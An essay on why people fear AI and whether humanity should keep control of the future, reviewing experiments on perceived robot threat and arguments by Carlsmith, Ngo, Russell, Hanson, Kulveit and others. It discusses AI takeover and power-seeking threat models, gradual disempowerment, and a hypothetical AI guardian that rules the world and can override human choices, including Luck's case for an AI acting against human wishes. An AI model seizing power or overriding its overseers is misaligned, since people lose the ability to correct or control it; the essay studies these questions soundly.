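If the theory is true, it complicates any simple account of why people fear AI, because the same need that makes some people refuse to delegate could make others eager for someone or something to take charge. A person who feels powerless might welcome a capable machine that kept the world in order, just as others welcome a strong leader.

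### From one person's choice to everyone's future

Most of these experiments test people's decisions about their own money or chocolate, with results that arrive within the hour. The demand for human control over the future is mostly about decisions that other people, many of them not yet born, will make. A woman who gives up £3 to pick her own shape may not care whether a stranger or a computer makes a choice for somebody else in 2150.

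In Owens and colleagues' quiz, people paid to avoid depending on another human being, so the control premium is not a preference for control by humans. If the same preference carried over to politics, it would count against rule by presidents and parliaments as well as rule by machines. A wish for personal control becomes a demand for human control only if people also object to machines in particular, as some experiments on the threat posed by robots and AI suggest, or feel that humanity's choices are in some sense their own.

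There is a little evidence about whether groups want control as individuals do. In one laboratory experiment, teams that made decisions smoothly placed much less value on the right to decide than individuals did, and often none, while teams that argued placed a very high value on it. It would be rash to extend a result from small teams to eight billion people, even though humanity argues too. If anything, the experiment suggests that a group's wish for control is not simply the sum of its members' wishes.

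Voting is perhaps a better comparison. Millions of people take the trouble to vote in national elections, although a single vote almost never changes the result. Some may value a tiny share in a collective decision, but others vote out of duty or habit. The complaints in *Scary Robots* were also about a collective matter, the development of AI, but partly about control by companies and governments.

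A more direct test, which none of these experiments ran, would let people pay a small amount to choose whether a committee of people or an AI system with an equally good record makes a decision that will affect strangers in fifty years. The person paying would have no say in the decision itself. Anyone who paid for the committee would want human control for some reason other than a wish to decide for themselves.

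## What do people fear in agents that are not human?

Someone who would pay to have a committee of strangers make a decision instead of an AI system may be afraid of the AI system. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened a series of essays with the shortest argument he knows for such a fear. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He often adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

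People may fear a second species for at least five reasons: it might be stronger than they are, want different things, behave unpredictably, make them less special or take their place. Writers often treat these fears as the same, but evidence for one is not evidence for another, and a safeguard that removes one may not remove the others.

### The second-species argument

Richard Ngo (2020) named this the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles*. Humans control the world more than any other animal does because their intelligence lets them organise complex societies and use advanced technology. Ngo argues that machines will eventually do these things better and that, if they don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

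Russell makes much the same point by comparing humans to gorillas. His "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says the difficulty is that people will have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, for example, but have never decided what happens to mice. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) makes the same objection with elephants and moths.

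Intelligence may also be the wrong explanation for human power. Carlsmith notes that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People do well largely because they inherit tools and knowledge from earlier generations. This objection is weaker against AI than it seems, because developers train language models on a huge amount of human writing, which gives the models much of the knowledge that the lone human lacks.

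Carlsmith gives more weight to another difference. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI. He adds that this control may not be enough to get the results they want. Evolution is not an encouraging precedent, because it selected humans for leaving descendants and they still invented contraception.

Carlsmith thinks the comparison justifies caution but does not establish that disaster is likely. He estimated the likelihood using a separate argument with six premises, which gave about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

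### Five fears

People often put the second-species argument in terms of aliens, as Carlsmith mentions. Suppose a fleet of them is on its way to Earth. Someone might dread its arrival for any of these reasons:

- *Superior power.* The aliens would win any conflict, as humans do against gorillas.
- *Alien aims.* The aliens might want something that humans find worthless or horrible, such as an Earth without oceans.
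- *Unpredictability.* Nobody can tell what the aliens will do next, even if everything they have done so far is harmless.
- *Lost status or uniqueness.* Humans would no longer be the cleverest beings around, and physicists might find their life's work in an alien school textbook.
- *Replacement.* The aliens might take people's jobs, and eventually their place on the planet, without attacking anyone.

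Each of these fears can exist without the others. If the aliens were kind, nobody would need to worry about their aims, but the physicists would feel no better. If they were feeble, people would have little reason to fear their strange wishes. Unpredictability is also different from power. A beginner at chess cannot predict a champion's moves but can easily predict that the champion will win.

The second-species argument depends on only two of these fears, superior power and alien aims. Ngo breaks it into four claims: that people will build AI much more intelligent than humans, that this AI will act autonomously in pursuit of large-scale goals, that those goals will conflict with human ones, and that the AI will gain control of humanity's future as a result. The argument would be just as strong if nobody minded being less clever than a machine, or if everyone could predict exactly what the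 machine would do.

The aims can also come from people. In the danger that Russell named after King Midas, people give a machine the wrong objective, and it can be catastrophic without becoming conscious or inventing goals of its own.

Carlsmith also explains why an agent is frightening in a way other hazards are not. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable agent whose goals conflicted with ours would try to defeat the people who wanted to stop it and would adapt when they changed their plans. If he is right, people should find a machine more threatening the more it seems to act on its own, and psychologists have tested this.

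### Machines that can disobey

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed people in the United States a video of robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. Viewers of the autonomous robots saw robots in general as more of a threat, both to human jobs, resources and safety (which the researchers call realistic threats) and to human identity and distinctiveness. They also had a more negative attitude to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of perceived threat helped to explain this hostility, but realistic threats often explained more of it.

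The threat to identity closely matches the fear of lost uniqueness. Realistic threats combine the fear of being replaced at work with the fear of a stronger agent that could hurt people, so it is unclear which fear mattered more. It is also unclear what the viewers disliked about autonomy, because the experiment presented independence and disobedience together. They may have objected only to the disobedience. A robot that works out for itself how to stack boxes is autonomous in one sense, even if it never refuses an order.

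The experiment also cannot show what people fear in the long run. Viewers could themselves lose a job to a robot or be injured by one, whereas human control over the future concerns what happens long after they are dead. Nor does the experiment show whether people who feel threatened by a disobedient robot are prejudiced against machines, as the economist Robin Hanson suspects many people who fear AI are.

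*Suspicious of AI?* (2025) comes closer to the fear of superior power. Its four studies, with 1,897 participants in total, examined beliefs that the authorities will use AI to oppress humanity, or that AI itself will oppress humanity. In a survey of 300 people, those who thought AI was more autonomous and less interdependent with humans held such beliefs more strongly. Two experiments with 400 people each varied how autonomous and interdependent AI seemed. Higher autonomy and lower interdependence both strengthened the beliefs, in most cases partly because they made AI seem more threatening to society.

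The finding about interdependence fits Butler's expectation that machines would treat people well as long as they needed people to feed and repair them. It also suggests that people worry about more than autonomy. They may tolerate an independent machine more readily if it still needs something from them.

Only some of these beliefs concern nonhuman agents. Someone who expects the authorities to use AI for oppression fears other people. The belief that AI itself will oppress humanity need not be a conspiracy theory in the ordinary sense, since a reader of Russell could hold a version of it without suspecting a secret plot. The studies concern what happens to humanity, so they are more relevant to long-run fears than a question about jobs would be. But people can believe that something will happen without fearing it, and neither the belief nor the fear shows how they would feel about an AI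 system that took power and then governed well.

In the last of the four studies, the researchers repeated one of the experiments with 400 people in the United States and 397 in China. They found the same pattern, although AI-related conspiracy beliefs differed between the two countries. The reaction to autonomous machines is therefore not peculiar to Americans, but two countries are too few to show whether it is universal.

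### What threatened people want from one another

Fear of machines may also change how people think human society should work. Compensatory control theory suggests that people who feel less in control because of robots may look for order in a strict hierarchy. Xu, Zhao and colleagues tested this idea in *Perceived Robot Threat Enhances Preference for Hierarchy*, which Dolan (2026) describes in *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort in unequal social structures*. The participants in all three experiments were Chinese.

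In the first experiment, 270 people read either an article about how robots might take over human jobs or one that played down the danger. Those who read the first article felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control preferred hierarchy more strongly.

The second experiment tested whether the loss of control caused the stronger preference for hierarchy. After reading one of the same articles, 400 people wrote about either a time when they had been firmly in control or an everyday routine. The threatening article increased the preference for hierarchy only among those who wrote about a routine. Remembering being in control apparently prevented this effect in the others.

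In the third experiment, 458 people watched robots either succeed or struggle at moving boxes, opening doors and holding conversations. They then read an essay describing either a world with strong laws that could handle the ethical problems of AI or a disordered world unprepared for them. The capable robots made people want more hierarchy at work only if they had read about the disordered world.

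The articles in the first two experiments mainly evoke the fear of being replaced at work rather than as a species. The videos in the third show what robots can do, which could raise the fear of replacement or of superior power. The researchers did not ask people in any of the experiments to imagine machines running the world. The second experiment also calls for caution, because writing about a memory may not reliably change a person's sense of control. A similar task had no effect in Hoogeveen and colleagues' study of religious belief.

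If the results hold up, fear of machines can make people more willing to let somebody else take charge. The third experiment also suggests that people worry less about capable machines when they believe institutions can cope with them.

Feng Yu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that Chinese culture is relatively accepting of unequal ranks, so it is unknown whether threatened people in more egalitarian societies would turn to hierarchy too. Yu also thinks the experiments may have mixed up robots with AI, which can threaten people in different ways.

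*Perceived robot threats reduce pro-social tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reports that in seven of eight studies, which included surveys and experiments, people who felt more threatened by robots were less inclined to help others. Part of the reason was anxiety on behalf of their group, and they withdrew their help mainly from people outside it. Fear of robots is therefore a poor basis for demanding that "humanity" stay in charge, since people who fear robots may feel less solidarity with most of the humans who would be in charge.

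### From one fear to another

People may not keep the five fears separate. In an experiment with 314 participants, reported in *Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace*, stories in which AI controls humans made people more anxious that AI would replace them in their jobs. The size of the effect depended on how useful they thought AI was, but not on how easy they found it to use. A survey of 1,189 people found a similar link between seeing AI as controlling humans and worrying about jobs.

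So a story about superior power increased people's fear of being replaced at work. Perhaps people who hear that machines might one day rule the world conclude that machines will also be good at jobs such as accounting. Or the story may make them more anxious about AI in general, and they express that anxiety when asked about jobs. The experiment measured anxiety about work, so it cannot show whether the stories made anyone more afraid of AI rule itself.

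The fear of lost uniqueness may be different, because people can change their minds about what makes them unique. In *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, Xu, Li and colleagues ran three experiments with 920 participants to test how people's view of humanity changes when robots seem capable of acting for themselves. The more agency people saw in robots, the less important they thought agency was to being human. Similarly, someone who took pride in human reasoning might decide, after losing at chess to a computer, that kindness matters more. Such adjustments could make lost uniqueness the easiest of the five fears to live with, but they would not help with the fear of superior power, since redefining humanity doesn't make a machine weaker.

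Few researchers have asked people directly about the long run. *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Participants rated statements such as "I fear for future generations if the technological singularity comes to reality" from 1 to 5. The average fear score was 3.38, slightly above the midpoint. People who were more afraid tended to have less favourable attitudes to AI, but the link was modest (correlation −0.30). General feelings about the singularity, such as optimism, were more closely linked to those attitudes (0.57).

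Even these questions do not separate the five fears. A person could agree with one statement, a concern that AI will "surpass human intelligence and become uncontrollable", because they dread being outclassed or because they expect to be overpowered. Fear for future generations could be fear of almost anything. The sample was also small, and more than half of it leaned left politically, so it is weak evidence of how common such fears are.

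Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, used language models to analyse 2,428 posts from two Reddit forums, one about the dangers of AI and the other about chatbot addiction. Fear was concentrated in posts about autonomy, control and technical risk. But the largest group of posts, well over a third of those sorted into themes, concerned people's difficulty in controlling their own use of chatbots. Since people who join such forums are already worried or struggling, the posts cannot show what the wider public fears.

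### Planning without feeling

None of these experiments was designed to vary the machine's aims, although the second-species argument depends on those aims. When people have no direct information about a machine's aims, they may guess them from the kind of mind it seems to have. Psychologists call judging what kind of mind something has "mind perception".

In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published a survey in which more than 2,000 people compared the mental abilities of characters such as a baby, a dog, an adult, a robot and God. The answers varied along two main dimensions. One was *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as hunger, pain and joy. The other was *agency*, the capacity to plan, remember and exercise self-control. People thought adults had plenty of both, babies had much experience but little agency, and the robot had some agency but hardly any experience.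 They were more willing to punish characters with agency and more reluctant to harm those with experience.

This suggests that if a machine seems to plan but not to feel, people will think it can do wrong but cannot be wronged, so they would readily blame it and have few qualms about switching it off. They might also fear its aims, because an agent that feels nothing cannot pity them. But unlike the robots in many stories of revolt, it would not feel wounded pride or resentment.

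Machines can also be more disturbing when they seem to have feelings. In a 2012 study, Kurt Gray and Wegner found that a computer that could supposedly feel unnerved people more than one that could supposedly plan and act. But people can find a machine eerie without expecting it to take over. The experiments on autonomy do not show which kind of mind people fear more, because some viewers might think a robot that disregards commands is coldly calculating, while others might think it is angry about having to serve.

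Carlsmith thinks people who write about AI risk encourage readers to picture an AI system as "a voracious, empty machine", so that being killed by it would be like being killed by a factory. He objects that whether something can feel is a separate question from whether it might kill you. Enemy soldiers, for example, feel fear and have mothers who worry about them, but they are still dangerous.

Carlsmith's main example is *Grizzly Man*, Werner Herzog's documentary about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers living among bears in Alaska and often spoke of his love for them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate Treadwell and his girlfriend. A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as if the bears were people in bear costumes. Herzog saw only "a half-bored interest in food" in the bears' faces. Carlsmith thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures but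 wrong to expect them to return his affection.

He expects AI to be harder to judge than bears, because developers train it to seem human and it may have incentives to appear more human, or more capable of feeling, than it is. It may also be funny, gracious and very good at understanding people. Someone who judges an AI's aims by how warm it seems could therefore trust a dangerous one or fear a harmless one.

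## Is the fear about AI, or about a future that will change anyway?

People who fear what an AI system might want seldom fear what their great-great-grandchildren might want, which Robin Hanson thinks is inconsistent. In 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he observed that most people dislike detailed pictures of the distant future and usually comfort themselves by calling such pictures science fiction. Language models made one of these pictures hard to dismiss. He thought much of the alarm that followed was fear of change, and that great change would come even without AI.

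His argument has three premises:

1. Human culture is very plastic, as anthropologists have shown by describing how differently people can live and what different things they can value.
2. Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly tracked changes in technology and the economy.
3. Those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within about a century.

Hanson concludes that our descendants will soon have values we would not endorse, even if nobody builds AI. This is value drift, an unchosen change in a population's values over time. If it happens fast enough, some of these descendants will share the world with us and have more power than we do. They will be "unaligned", a word people normally use for machines.

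Hanson compares this future with the takeover that most worried his followers on Twitter, in which a single AI rapidly improves itself, conquers the world and kills everyone. He concedes three differences. The successors in a takeover come from "metal and math" instead of sex and parenting, though he questions whether that matters so much. The change is also much faster, though he finds that speed implausible. And a single AI is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans.

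This last difference matters because the obsolete humans die in the takeover, whereas in a world of drift they might retire and live off their investments. But Hanson says this is far from assured if culture changes as much in a decade as it now does in a thousand years.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true within limits. The literary scholar C. S. Lewis filled an appendix to *The Abolition of Man* (1943) with similar moral rules from ancient Egypt, Babylon, China and elsewhere, including duties to parents and bans on murder. He picked examples that agree, so we can learn little from them about how much cultures differ overall. But if some values recur wherever there are humans, our descendants may never drift far from them, whereas a machine's values need not have any comparable limit.

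The second premise is hard to check because nobody has a good measure of how fast values change. Farming and industry clearly altered how people thought about family, work and war, but that doesn't mean values would change fifty times faster if the economy grew fifty times faster. Values change partly because the young replace the old, which takes decades however fast the economy grows. A woman of sixty could see every industry transformed within a year and still hold the same views about honesty. For values to change as fast as the economy, people would have to revise them far more readily than they do now, or much of the population would have to consist of minds that run faster than ours.

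The third premise is a forecast based on two past jumps in growth, one with farming and one with industry, which are few to extrapolate from. The forecast is also extreme. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and at fifty times that pace it would double in less than six months. Machines that do human work are the most obvious way to get there. Hanson's favourite alternative is the "em", a copy of a human brain, run on a computer, that its makers can duplicate and speed up. He considers ems far more human than other kinds of AI, but many people who fear AI would surely fear ems too. Carlsmith notes that a future "without AI" is not a clear-cut category.

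The case for slow drift is good, but people now alive would meet powerful strangers only if AI, or something very like it, sped up the change. Even then, different values need not lead to violence. Grandparents and grandchildren often disagree about religion and sex without trying to kill one another. Hanson asks in reply how sure people are that future humans would be gentler to the old than AI would.

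### The charge of prejudice

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson accuses people of "othering" AI, by which he means treating a group as dangerously different in order to exclude or dominate it. He blames this partly on prejudice against the idea of a metal mind and partly on fear of change, which grows because people know so little about future AI.

He supports the charge with reasons to expect AI to be fairly familiar. Companies will design AI systems to fill jobs and social roles that people fill now, so the systems will have to think and act roughly as people do. When a system misbehaves, it mostly harms its makers and their customers, which gives them a reason to test it in unusual situations and watch for deception.

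Hanson also argues that humans stay peaceful more from fear of the consequences than from kindness. Working adults could band together, kill all retirees and take their savings. He thinks they refrain mostly because they fear punishment and disapproval, and because anyone who starts such a revolution might be a victim of the next one. The same risks could restrain AI systems that don't care about us.

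In Carlsmith's reconstruction, people fear AI more than they fear future humans because they think AI is more likely to murder, steal and overthrow governments, and more likely to want a future with nothing of value in it. The charge that this extra fear is mere partiality depends on whether AI really is more likely to do or want these things. If it is, the fear is reasonable, just as it is reasonable to fear a neighbour who is "different" because he enjoys murder.

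Carlsmith thinks Hanson doesn't argue enough for the claim that AI will be familiar. Training a system to fit into the human economy does not show that it will have human values. A system could do an accountant's work perfectly without caring about anything accountants care about. Hanson also assumes that laws will keep protecting people when AI systems hold most of the hard power. Fear of the police restrains a burglar because the police are stronger than he is, but it would not restrain the police themselves. The accusation of bias against silicon also doesn't fit the people Hanson most often criticises, many of whom would happily extend moral concern to digital minds that could suffer.

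One commenter thought the essay had missed part of Hanson's point. Clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they joined forces, but they never do, because they don't think of themselves as a side. AI systems might not unite either, and future struggles for power could have humans and machines on both sides. Another commenter replied that this helps only if many of the systems are reliably aligned. Otherwise people might fare as badly as peasants in a war between two kings, whichever king wins.

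### If our descendants are strangers too

Hanson also argues that future humans will be more alien than people expect. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how much our values would horrify ancient Greeks who had time to think about them, but he accepts the claim for the sake of argument. If human values will drift until our descendants build a world that is worthless by our standards, then anyone who cares whether the future has value has a reason to seek more control, over humans as well as machines. Hanson wanted to show that the fear of AI is excessive, but his argument may instead give people a reason to fear future humans too.

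Carlsmith asks whether the Greeks themselves, after careful thought, would be glad that they did not manage to make us more Greek. He thinks our own gladness is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. Beings who loved causing pain would also be grateful that nobody had interfered. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If good arguments would have changed his mind, then finding a way to keep later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

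That is a reason to leave later generations free to disagree with us, but only if reasoning helped cause the change. Hanson says it played little part. He thinks the Greeks would still be appalled after hearing all our arguments, and that we should still follow their example and leave the future alone. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why, since we would be accepting a world that would appal us as ours would appal the Greeks.

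Hanson could reply that controlling the future would do more harm than letting it drift. He argues that if people could foresee every change, they might vote against each one until progress stopped, much as the public turned against nuclear energy about fifty years ago. In Quillette he says that a central power that allows only widely approved changes may be worth considering, but that AI is not the fundamental problem it would address. He has since treated cultural drift as a problem in its own right, and thinks most possible solutions would give humanity little conscious collective control.

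People can have more control over the future without freezing today's opinions or brainwashing anyone. Carlsmith imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. Someone diverts it towards a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Nobody has tampered with Sally's mind, because she never exists. Carlsmith is still uneasy about choosing what kind of people there will be, and thinks anyone who wants to align AI should be too.

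### Deep atheism

Some writers on AI want far more control than this. In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith traces this wish to an attitude he calls deep atheism. Like what he calls shallow atheism, it denies that a good God made the world, but it also doesn't trust nature or intelligence alone to produce good outcomes.

His model for it is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the idea that misaligned AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky grew up in an Orthodox Jewish family and says that breaking with the religion destroyed his basic trust in the sanity of the people around him. After his brother Yehuda died at nineteen, he wrote that there was no God to be angry with, so his anger "burns to tear apart the way-things-are". He also wrote that a rescuer has no rescuer of his own, "only nothingness above".

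A series of steps leads from mistrust to a wish to steer everything. The first step concerns matter in general. If you shake a box of sand, you will almost certainly not get a sandcastle, and if good things are like sandcastles, whatever nobody arranges will probably be worthless. Greater intelligence does not solve this if, as Bostrom argued, it can serve almost any goal. A chess program that improves enormously will keep playing chess and will not start helping the poor.

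Competition can't be trusted to produce a good future either. The blogger Scott Alexander personified it as Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children. Competition rewards power, so whoever is willing to trade something good for power has an advantage. Yudkowsky writes, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes." On this view, the only option left is for someone with the right values to steer deliberately.

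Alexander takes this reasoning to its conclusion and proposes, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, to install "a Gardener over the entire universe" who would promote human values and keep competition from eroding them. He admits that coordinating everything from above risks producing a Stalin.

The step about sand depends on what a person values. Carlsmith points out that someone who cares only about preventing suffering should be pleased with most arrangements of sand, since sand doesn't suffer. Nature is also evidence, and deep atheists may be too ready to think the worst of it. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which a biologist bred beetles for small populations and, he says, got adults that ate eggs and larvae. Carlsmith looked up the paper and found that those beetles ate fewer than the control group. But he has many other examples of brutality in nature, such as wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars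 alive from the inside.

Trust can also rest on evidence. A patient may have good grounds for believing her surgeon, and checking everything herself would waste time and probably lead to a worse result. Nielsen (2025), in *Notes on deep atheism*, thinks people often come to deep atheism through formative experiences, such as a personal tragedy, and hold it more as an emotional disposition than as an intellectual belief. He contrasts it with "optimistic cosmism", which gives weight to how many surprisingly good things the universe contains.

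The final step, from mistrusting other agents to wanting people with the right values in control, threatens the idea of *human* control. Yudkowsky thinks value is so fragile that a powerful agent with slightly wrong values could create a worthless world. Carlsmith notes that the same reasoning applies between humans. If you and your mother each became superintelligent and rearranged the universe to fit your own values exactly, hers might look as empty to you as a universe of paperclips. Writers on AI risk often assume that humans would agree closely enough to avoid this, but Carlsmith has not heard an argument that shows they would. Without one, a consistent deep atheist has little reason to want humanity in charge and would prefer to have sole control.

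### Power over people not yet born

Lewis had worried about such a person decades earlier, in lectures he gave in February 1943. He argued that what we call Man's power over Nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument". An aeroplane lets people fly, for example, but those who own aeroplanes can refuse to carry other people.

Every generation shapes the next, which partly escapes that influence by rebelling. If one generation learned to make its descendants exactly as it pleased, through eugenics and scientific education, everyone born afterwards would be weaker than people are now, however impressive their machines. Most members of the ruling generation would have no say either, since a few planners, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would make the decisions.

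C.S. Lewis thought the Conditioners, his name for the people who would shape future generations, would differ from earlier teachers in more than power. Earlier teachers passed on a morality that they believed bound them as well as their pupils. The Conditioners would regard morality as something they manufacture, so they could not use it to decide what to manufacture. They would have only their own impulses to go by, and these come from nature. He concluded that humanity's final victory over nature would leave humanity ruled by natural impulses.

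This last step is doubtful for anyone who does not share Lewis's belief in an objective moral order. People who think values come from human psychology would say that a planner can still love the people she is planning for. Lewis's point about power does not depend on an objective moral order, and it applies both to Alexander's Gardener and to any company that chooses the values of an AI system that will later run much of the world.

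But no generation can avoid influencing the next. Parents who refuse to teach their children anything leave the job to schools, advertisers and other children. Carlsmith responds by distinguishing between ways of exerting influence. We accept rational debate and condemn brainwashing, and we let a neighbour spend his weekends on a dull hobby in his own backyard even if we think he could use them better. Carlsmith wants people to bring these liberal habits to decisions about AI and about later generations. The habits would rule out the Gardener's more thorough forms of control. They are less help with a question that *The Invention of Man* (2008), a reply to Lewis, raises about what principles should guide people who reshape their own minds, when the mind that would judge the result is also the thing they are changing.

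### Did humans ever have control?

If values drift and competition determines most outcomes, perhaps humanity has no control to lose. People never collectively decided to take up farming, or to adopt the ideas about property and rank that spread with it. Alexander calls Moloch and similar forces the "current rulers of the universe". Winner describes a similar lack of control among residents of a city built around the car.

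Human choices have largely determined the course of events for thousands of years, even though successes like the repair of the ozone layer are rare. It was people who cleared the fields and bought the looms. People have also got much of what they wanted from institutions that nobody directed.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. A factory owner who despises his workers must still pay them enough to turn up. A king needs soldiers who will fight and farmers who can pay taxes, and a song dies out if nobody enjoys singing it.

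AI could remove that need even if every system does what its owner asks. Firms that replace people with cheaper and better machines will drive out firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. As machines produce more of the culture and pass it on to one another, stories and ideas that do people no good could spread. Voters might try to protect themselves by law, but companies that profit from replacing them would use their growing wealth to influence the law and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and that people might eventually be unable to secure even what they need to stay alive.

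David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that liberal democracy is a historical "aberration", which arose because states needed educated and free citizens to compete. He estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. That figure is one researcher's judgement, but the argument gives a reason to fear AI in particular that Hanson's comparison with ordinary change leaves out. Earlier changes altered what people wanted, and often who ruled them, but every ruler still depended on people.

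It also weakens Hanson's own plan for the transition. In Quillette he expects wealth to shift towards AI systems and whoever owns them or the land, energy and hardware they run on. Almost everyone else could suddenly lose the ability to earn a living. He recommends insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if machines took most jobs. But these policies would be worth only what courts would enforce, and Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think courts and governments would come to care less about the policyholders.

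Hanson's retired people are a less reassuring precedent than they seem. They vote, and their children love them. Every worker also expects to be old one day, whereas AI systems have no prospect of becoming human.

States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, because they too can manage without taxing their citizens' work. Several are autocracies, but Norway has remained a democracy, though it was one before it found oil. This suggests that good institutions can survive for at least decades after a government stops needing its people's taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and hospitals, and in the future Kulveit and colleagues describe, it would not.

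Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as if it determined social change. They include plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and none that slows the process down, so society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. People also act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI could alone set off mass movements and conflict before the technology arrives, a break in social life that Jedlička calls a social singularity.

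He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect competition and the influence of wealthy companies to weaken it. Who is right may depend on when people resist. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and governments hesitate to fire on crowds partly because soldiers may refuse the order. Both pressures are strongest while machines still do little of the work, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

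## Would human control matter if AI ruled well?

Kulveit and colleagues fear that rulers might neglect people they no longer needed, but an AI ruler might also look after people very well. If we assume it would, we can better see whether human control matters for any reason besides safety.

We can imagine an AI guardian that governs the whole world. It knows better than people do what makes their lives go well, and it cares about them for their own sake. It will never change its aims, break down or fall into the hands of a faction. People have good evidence of all this. Nobody knows how to build such a guardian, and it may be impossible. But if anything is still wrong with its rule, the reason must be something other than its mistakes.

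The idea is much older than computers. Plato wanted philosophers to rule, and in 1861 John Stuart Mill imagined a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who managed everything for a passive people. The political scientist Robert Dahl called such proposals guardianship and objected that no group of people has ever shown the knowledge and virtue that guardianship requires. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that a superintelligent machine might meet the requirement for knowledge. Dahl's readers would then have to decide whether guardianship is wrong only because humans make poor guardians.

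### The argument that lapses

The most common argument for human control is instrumental, meaning that it values control for its results:

1. How well the future goes depends largely on who controls it.
2. Other agents would probably use that control worse than humans would.
3. So humans should keep it.

The second premise is not true of the guardian, so the argument no longer supports human control. It may even support giving the guardian control, since people have used their power to fight wars and build factory farms.

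Mill thought that people who decide nothing lose the ability to decide. But this loss harms people, so a wise guardian would take the harm into account. It might let towns run their own schools and make some bad decisions, as a good teacher lets pupils get their sums wrong. It can respond in the same way to any complaint that its rule makes people's lives worse.

Rost considers good results the strongest defence of AI rule but finds a regress in it. Someone has to judge the results independently, which requires good measures, but the AI may be the only agent able to tell whether those measures capture what people value. If the AI reports that loneliness has halved, people may be unable to check whether it measured loneliness well. This is a serious objection to any AI ruler that somebody might actually build, but it does not apply to the guardian, because we have supposed that people have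 the evidence they need.

### A kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit, whose view of domination Bales draws on, would object to the guardian. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to another's unchecked power. In his example, a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used this theory to argue against building even a friendly superintelligence. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument step by step before criticising it. Slightly simplified, and applied to the guardian, it runs:

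1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices without their control.
3. The guardian would have that power, however kindly it used it.
4. So people should not want the guardian to exist.

Consulting people, as good governments do, would not solve the problem, because nobody could overthrow the guardian. Sparrow thinks the ultimate check on a government is that its citizens could overthrow it. He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye as equals. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said computers might keep us as pets if we were lucky, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak has said we want to be "the family pet". Even a well-treated pet fails the eyeball test, because it is not its owner's equal.

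Luck objects that anyone who accepts the argument should want God not to exist, whether or not they believe he does. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God could also interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him. Some atheists willingly accept that conclusion, but Luck expects other people to resist it, and he thinks the first premise is mistaken.

Luck compares two futures in which humans grow decadent and decide to attack every civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests and stops them. The second AI dominates humans, but its future is clearly better. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while a good ruler can still step in for the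 right reasons. In the more familiar case of parents, the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that children could grow up without domination only if they gave up more important things, such as adequate care and intimacy.

These cases show that other things can outweigh freedom, but not that losing it is harmless. Parents gradually give up their power as their children grow, which makes sense only if that power had a drawback all along. The guardian would keep its power permanently, including over billions of people who would never attack anybody. Luck does not claim that a friendly AI would be good, only that the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad, provided the AI was the right kind of ruler. His examples do not establish this narrower claim.

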